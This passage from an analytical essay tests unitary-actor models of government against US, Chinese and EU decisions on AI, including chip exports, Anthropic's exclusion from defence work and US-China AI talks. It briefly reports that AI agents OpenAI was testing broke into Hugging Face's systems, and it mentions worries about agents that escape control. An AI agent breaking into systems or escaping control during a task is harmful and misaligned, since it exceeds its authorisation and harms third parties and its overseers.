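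The two rulings can stand together, and the department needed only one of its two attempts to succeed, just as the Navy needed only one of its Polaris teams to succeed. The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but the exclusion is clearly not yet secure.

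Other agencies can still use Anthropic's products under the September ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was working voluntarily with the company while the Defense Department was excluding it. A unitary government could reasonably do both, because testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't require anyone to rely on it in battle. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean the two departments were in conflict.

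Hegseth's position is roughly what someone would write in a role brief for a defence secretary. The three appeals judges, by contrast, disagreed with one another even though they held the same office and Republican presidents had nominated all of them. Trump had no government agency to override, since he and Hegseth agreed from the start.

Anthropic openly refused the department and then sued, rather than going around it. The American companies in *Intelligence Rising* often hid their work on autonomous weapons, but the game allowed lawsuits only over takeovers. A company that can go to court has less need to hide its disagreement, so the game's rules may have encouraged secrecy.

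A unitary model of the government would not have been much use for predicting Anthropic's exclusion, because it could explain either outcome after the fact. A single strategic player in a race with China might keep a leading American AI model in its armed forces. It might also punish one supplier so that the others accept its terms, and Judge Lin thought that the government had meant to make an example of Anthropic. A unitary model would also have treated the exclusion as settled in March, although the outcome depended on judges who answer to neither Trump nor Hegseth.

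### The response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in its August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The White House was already considering stronger controls in May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about hacking. It was discussing whether to require companies to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to drug approval, according to National Law Review.

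By 14 September, Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said that the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September, 78 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with no legal force. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

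Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its task includes consulting consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, an unusual list for an intelligence chief, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 5 November, the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with him. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That remit does not obviously cover AI agents that break into a company during a test.

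Other parts of the government were investigating the companies while Trump was negotiating with them. On 9 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley was reported to have opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it, although it may have given the investigators more to ask about.

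By early December, the incidents had produced new offices, inquiries and proposals, but no binding federal safety rule for AI models. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety. Trahan was adding wider incident reporting to the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders in his own party were lobbying against the panel to protect their jurisdictions, a traditional form of bureaucratic politics.

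A simulation that represented the government as a single player with Trump's stated preferences would have predicted the main outcome, a voluntary arrangement with no new regulator. It would not have predicted the FTC's inquiry or Hawley's, but neither had changed what the government required of the companies by December. The inquiries could matter later if their findings give Congress a reason to act.

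### Quiet agreement leaves few traces

All four decisions attracted attention partly because people fought over them, and a sample like this will exaggerate how often a government is divided. Suppose officials make 100 decisions on AI and disagree seriously about 20. If newspapers report 80 per cent of the disputed decisions and 10 per cent of the others, readers will hear about 16 disputed decisions and 8 others. Two-thirds of the decisions they hear about will be disputed, although the true share is one-fifth.

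On 3 December, senators from both parties attacked Huang at a televised committee hearing. Shortly before it began, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had privately given final approval for the three chip measures. The public learned of this only because people familiar with the talks spoke anonymously. The approval did more to change the law than the hearing did, although it was much harder to observe.

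The H200 licences received even less publicity. The full figures for approvals up to 11 May became public only on 19 November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published them. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The published totals do not show whether the Defense Department objected to those licences, agreed to them, or listed a company only after its licence was approved.

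Private disputes can also stay hidden. Officials who lose an argument may say nothing in order to keep their jobs, and those who talk to reporters often want to influence the next decision. Rubio's resistance to the Blackwell sale became known through unnamed sources, but the same report does not give his view of the H200, so he may have accepted it or lost the argument. A fairer sample would include every licence application or every AI rule from one year, whether or not it made the news. Researchers would then record which departments objected and how long each took to answer.

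### The four decisions compared

The record partly supports the suspicion that exercises create artificial friction. In 2025 and 2026, the executive branch made a deal on the H20, wrote rules on the H200 and on rented chips, ordered a campaign against state laws, excluded Anthropic from defence work and signed the September accord. *Intelligence Rising*'s limit of two policy actions every two years is therefore much too strict. But the game has no midterm elections, no state governments and no court that can leave a decision unsettled for nine months, and each of these affected at least one of the four decisions.

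| | Chip exports | State AI laws | Anthropic | 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did positions follow offices?** | Partly: the State Department's did, but the head of export controls defended sales | Mostly, among governors and state attorneys general | Yes at the Defense Department, not among the judges | Little evidence, except among House committee leaders |
| **Days from proposal to decision** | About a week from Huang's meeting with Trump, then 38 to the rule | 163 from the Senate vote to the order, at most 40 from the draft | At most 30 from the public dispute to the exclusion | 78 from the attack to the accord |
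| **Did the president override an agency?** | None reported on the H200, though the Treasury and National Security Council directed Commerce on rented chips | None reported | No, he backed the Defense Department | Unclear: the White House had discussed stricter controls in May |
| **Did a company go around an agency?** | Yes, Nvidia went to the president and Congress | None reported, though xAI sued Colorado | No, Anthropic refused openly and sued | None reported |
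| **Did the government carry it out?** | Slowly: few chips shipped by July, more by October, then Nvidia stopped | Partly: lawsuits began, other steps came late, no federal law passed | Yes under one law, while a court ruled against the use of the other | New offices exist, but the accord is voluntary |
| **Would a unitary model have predicted it?** | The choice of chips, but not the pace or Congress's reversal | No | Not reliably, and not the split in the courts | The voluntary accord, but not the inquiries |

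## How China and the European Union have made decisions on AI

American disputes over AI often end up in court or before a congressional committee, where outsiders can follow them. China's leaders settle most of their disputes in private, so an observer can easily assume they agree when they don't. The European Union publishes enough about its lawmaking for anyone to work out how many days passed between stages.

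### Bargaining in an authoritarian state

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg (1988), in *Policy Making in China*, studied how the Chinese state made major energy decisions, including those on offshore oil and the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority was fragmented below the top leaders. Ministries and provinces held the same rank, so neither could give the other binding orders. A big project needed the agreement of many bodies with something to lose. Political scientists call this account "fragmented authoritarianism". Chinese leaders were already discussing the dam in the 1950s, but the national legislature did not approve it until 1992, with about a third of the delegates voting against it or abstaining.

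Andrew Mertha revised the theory in 2009 in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*. He thought that the rules of bargaining still applied but that more people had begun to take part. Journalists, campaign groups and officials not usually involved could change a policy if they framed the issue well. Mertha compared three disputes over hydropower, then extended the idea beyond domestic policy to talks between China and the United States on child car seats.

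In 2020, a Chinese magazine caused an outcry by describing how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to drive dangerously. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has linked the outcry to protections for workers in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

Critics of the theory say that Xi Jinping has centralised power since he became party leader in 2012. He chairs several party commissions that rank above the ministries, and in 2018 the legislature removed the limit on presidential terms. In a 2018 article, Susan Shirk called this a return to personalistic rule. On this view, officials may still disagree, but Xi can settle any dispute he notices. Krasner's argument about American presidents is similar and has the same weakness, because Xi cannot pay attention to everything either.

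Centralisation may also produce a different kind of friction. In her 2022 book *Overreach*, Shirk argues that officials who compete to show loyalty carry out the leader's wishes too zealously. The leader ends up with a policy he did not choose, as he also does in Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account, where ministries stall orders they dislike.

Purges in China could be a sign of either strong or weak control over officials. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that in November 2026 the authorities placed a member of the Politburo, the party's top body of about two dozen people, under investigation, the fourth in the current five-year cycle. A leader who can remove such senior officials is very powerful, but he may be removing them because he doubts that they obey him.

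### Who handles AI in Beijing

Several bodies share the work, and their interests differ.

| Body | Work on AI | What it mainly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Rules for online services, algorithms and data | Control over political content, and secure networks |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Strong domestic suppliers and wide use of AI in factories |
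| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research programmes and ethics reviews | Scientific progress and a continued role in directing it |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, including data centres and energy | Growth, and less dependence on foreign technology |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade talks | Access to foreign markets and technology, and leverage over rivals |
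| Party commissions on cyberspace and on science and technology | Coordination of the ministries | Progress on the leadership's priorities |

The CAC is also the office of the party's cyberspace commission, which Xi chairs, so other ministries cannot treat it as an ordinary agency. The science ministry lost some of its responsibilities in 2023, when the party set up its commission on science and technology. The industry ministry states its priorities publicly. According to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, one of its officials told a conference in Beijing that the ministry would keep supporting breakthroughs in advanced chips and algorithms.

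In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan describes policy as passing through several layers, in which events create a demand for rules, party ideology narrows the options, scholars and company researchers propose ideas, and the bureaucracy writes the text. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, emphasizes hierarchy more in her book *High Wire* (2024). In her account, the top leaders set a direction with limited information, agencies go too far, and the leaders pull them back once the economic damage becomes clear. She has also argued that China regulates AI companies quite leniently except where they threaten control over information.

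Sheehan's account suggests that a simulation should include role briefs for scholars and companies as well as ministries. Zhang's account suggests that it should have a leader who intervenes late and agencies that guess what he wants.

### Ninety days to soften a rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It issued the final version with six other bodies on 10 July, 90 days later, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

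| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public in China | Only services offered to the public, with research and internal use left out |
| **Accuracy of output** | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| **Training data** | Providers must guarantee that the data are truthful and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve the data |
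| **Forbidden output** | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Correct the problem, with no deadline for retraining |
| **Users' identity** | Providers must require real names | No such requirement in these rules |
| **Political content** | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold core socialist values |

The draft would have exposed every company to punishment, because no developer of a language model could have guaranteed true output or perfectly accurate training data. The final text instead requires companies to make an effort. The new signatories included the NDRC and the industry and science ministries, which each have a reason to want the AI industry to grow. Their signatures are consistent with a bargain in which the CAC kept its rule on political content and gave way on most of the requirements that would have held companies back.

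A single decision-maker could have produced the same changes. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo called for paying attention to the development of artificial general intelligence, creating an environment that encourages innovation, and guarding against risks. The CAC may have followed that signal. It may also have learned from public comments that its demands were impossible to meet. The government did not publish the ministries' objections, so readers cannot tell from the two texts who made the changes.

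China's speed here is evidence against heavy bureaucratic friction. The US Federal Trade Commission took more than twice as long just to request comments on a policy statement that Trump had ordered. But China has moved slowly on a general AI law, which the State Council, its cabinet, included in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped from the plan for 2025. Agencies seem to agree more easily on a narrow, provisional rule than on a law that would settle permanently who is in charge.

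### Buying Nvidia's chips, or not

China's decisions about Nvidia involve three aims that are hard to satisfy together. Security officials distrust American hardware, planners want customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba want the best chips they can get.

After the United States agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, the Chinese government became the obstacle to sales. On 31 July, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips.

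China found it harder to turn down the H200, a much faster chip. In mid-January 2026, about five weeks after Trump said he would allow its sale, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let the chip in. On 28 January, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for large internet companies. But few H200s reached China for months after that.

Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed Chinese policy for the weak sales of the H200. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he mentions a "paucity of orders" for the chip as the Chinese try to build their own chip industry. Bessent had an interest in this explanation because it makes American controls look less important.

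Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Hindustan Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. When the United States moved to stop the rentals in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry protested. The ministry was therefore defending companies' access to American chips abroad after other parts of the government had discouraged them from buying such chips at home.

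A single planner could have made all of these decisions, even though they look like the result of bureaucratic politics. A planner who wanted both a domestic chip industry and competitive AI companies might keep American chips out of state data centres, make exceptions for the leading laboratories and object to every foreign restriction. The reversal in January could have come from a dispute, a change of mind or an attempt to get better terms from Nvidia. Contradictory orders from two agencies to the same company at the same time would be much better evidence of a divided state, but none of these episodes includes a documented case of that.

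Such evidence is hard to find because Chinese politics is closed. Most of what outsiders know about the chip orders comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. An employee of a technology company may know what the CAC told the company, but probably not what the NDRC told the CAC. Chinese officials risk much more by talking than American officials do. Outsiders can say with some confidence that Chinese agencies have different tasks and that policy changed several times. They can't say how often the agencies fought or who won, so a simulation that shows constant battles between Chinese ministries would be as speculative as one that shows none.

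### Europe postpones its own law

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in products. Companies must assess the risks, keep records and ensure human oversight. The law set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI in products that already had their own safety rules.

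On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said the next day that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November.

| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' open letter | 3 July 2025 | |
| Commission's proposal | 19 November 2025 | 139 |
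| Position of the Council, which represents the member states | 13 March 2026 | 114 |
| Parliament's position | 26 March 2026 | 13 |
| Provisional deal between Council and Parliament | 7 May 2026 | 42 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | 81 |

The postponement of the high-risk duties came into force 250 days after the Commission proposed it and six days before the first of them would have applied. Most of these duties now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

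Industry pressure was only part of the reason for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the law. Those states had an interest in a delay that would also hide their own lateness. An exercise with one player for the EU would miss both problems, and so would most exercises with several EU players, since few designers would think to give a standards committee a role.

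The Commission could not postpone the law alone. It needed a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. It had suggested that the duties begin when the standards were ready, and no later than set final dates. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates and chose those final dates. They also added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A negotiating session in late April ended without agreement on how the Act should apply to products with their own safety laws, but the two sides reached a deal nine days later.

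Veto players normally protect the policy in force. In this case, the existing law already scheduled new duties for August, so blocking the postponement would have let them begin. The deadline gave the governments and parties that wanted a delay a reason to compromise, but it also let their opponents threaten to block the postponement. Designers of exercises could likewise set a date on which something happens unless the players agree to stop it.

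A model that treats the EU as a single actor could have predicted that it would postpone duties that companies weren't ready for. New information about the standards could also explain why the Commission changed its mind. But the model would have had trouble predicting the timing and the bans added to the postponement. The timing might matter most to a foreign government. A spokesman's assurance lasted less than five months, but the law could change only after 250 days of public proposals and votes. Because the EU takes a long time to make or undo commitments in law, a partner has time to react.

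### One dialogue under two names

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry on an "intergovernmental dialogue". Bessent promised a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent said afterwards he expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control.

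Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a "dialogue on artificial intelligence", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American government called the same dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, presents the name as agreed by both leaders, which is the American version. Three days after the summit announcement, the headline of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) still used "AI".

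The two governments may have chosen their words for audiences at home. Trump also used "super intelligence" for domestic projects, including the September accord with technology companies, so a shared name would have let him present the talks as a success for his preferred term. Chinese ministries had built years of plans around the phrase "artificial intelligence" and had no obvious reason to replace it with an American president's term.

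Yet simpler explanations fit at least as well. Trump called the old term inaccurate and seems to have changed it because he disliked it. The Chinese ministry's reply looks like ordinary diplomatic courtesy. The terms may also reflect different priorities, since American laboratories talk about building superintelligence while Chinese industrial policy concentrates on putting AI to use. The name would matter in Putnam's sense only if someone whose approval was needed would accept the deal under one name and reject it under the other. Nothing suggests that any senator, general or ministry would have done so.

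A more important difference appeared after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human involved. China's published account says the two countries should keep AI under human control, but it mentions no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. No written statement after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

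Domestic politics could help explain the lack of a written text. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a written limit on military AI would have looked somewhat like that. It would also have invited questions from Congress and the Pentagon. Xi commands the Chinese military through the party's military commission, but Chinese officers have their own reason to dislike a limit. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that they hope AI will let them act faster than their opponents.

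Keeping the understanding vague avoids a domestic political fight, but it gives subordinates no definite instructions. For example, it isn't clear whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. A treasury secretary announced the American promise, and the Defense Department would have to keep it.

### Did the November round happen?

By early December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the promised round took place. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and said that preparations were under way within the trade talks. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi had met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month, so the summit doesn't seem to have counted as the second round. Officials may have met without publicity or missed the date.

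Little about the preparations had been made public. The Chinese account of a 6 November call between He, Bessent and the American trade representative, 央广网's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), covers trade and China's objections to recent American restrictions but does not mention AI. A few days later, Bessent said that the next session would cover methods for testing models and a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

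The channel depends on domestic arrangements that the leaders can't create through talks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need a system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, some of them within an hour, although those rules do not cover every kind of AI failure. The United States has no federal equivalent for AI models, but California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Trump's allies in Congress want to override California's law, among others, so the president's domestic policy could remove a source of warnings for the channel with China.

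Military talks give a clearer sign of internal friction. After the September visit, Beijing disclosed that the Chinese and American militaries were negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. Disagreements among American officials had slowed progress, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The memorandum concerns encounters between ships and aircraft, not AI, but an AI agreement with military limits would have to go through some of the same offices.

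### How China read American disunity

The American rule against renting restricted chips came out three days before the Shenzhen summit. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. But on 24 November, China extended its pause on a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports. Under a grim trigger strategy, China would have ended its own restraint as soon as the rule came out.

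Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Hindustan Times that Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. The breach might be what Putnam calls involuntary, in which case retaliation could weaken the one American who wanted to keep the deal. Bessent gave Beijing some reason to think the breach was involuntary by playing down differences he had voiced with the commerce secretary over chips and insisting that everyone would follow Trump's instructions.

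China had other reasons to wait. Xi is likely to seek a fourth term at the 2027 party congress and would not welcome a trade war. Beijing also kept the option of retaliating later, and may have planned the extension before the dispute. A China acting as a single decision-maker with a long view could have behaved the same way. The single-actor model fails more clearly for the United States, because an accurate Chinese player would have to treat the United States as divided.

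### When only one side can break its word

Exercises that model internal divisions in the United States but treat China as a single actor can mislead players about how likely an agreement is to hold and who would break it. Suppose that each country has a 70 per cent chance of carrying out its side of an AI agreement, independently of the other. Out of 100 agreements, 49 would hold, and China would be at fault in 30 of the 51 failures, including nine in which both countries broke the agreement. If an exercise instead assumes that China always carries out its side, 70 would hold, and the United States would be to blame for all 30 failures.

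The error shrinks if Xi can enforce what he signs. At a 95 per cent chance of Chinese compliance, about 67 of the 100 agreements would hold, close to the exercise's 70. But the evidence from China does not support using one figure for every kind of promise. The leadership gets its way quickly on political content, where companies know it is watching. It has less control over where companies get computing power, since the rental and smuggling estimates describe much activity outside official channels.

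An undivided Chinese team is therefore most defensible when the promise concerns a decision Xi makes himself, such as extending a tariff truce, but it is a poor choice when laboratories, provinces or military units must comply for years. For those promises, designers could give a Chinese company its own goals and let an agency delay or exceed an order, then run the same scenario with both the undivided and divided teams. Outsiders don't know how often such things happen, so either version alone would rest on a guess, however confident its role briefs.

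The incident channel would suit such a test. After an accident in a Chinese laboratory, the company would have to tell a regulator, the regulator would have to tell the leadership, and someone would have to decide to warn Washington. The American side would face the same three decisions, so an exercise that divides only the United States into separate actors would test just one of the two reporting chains.
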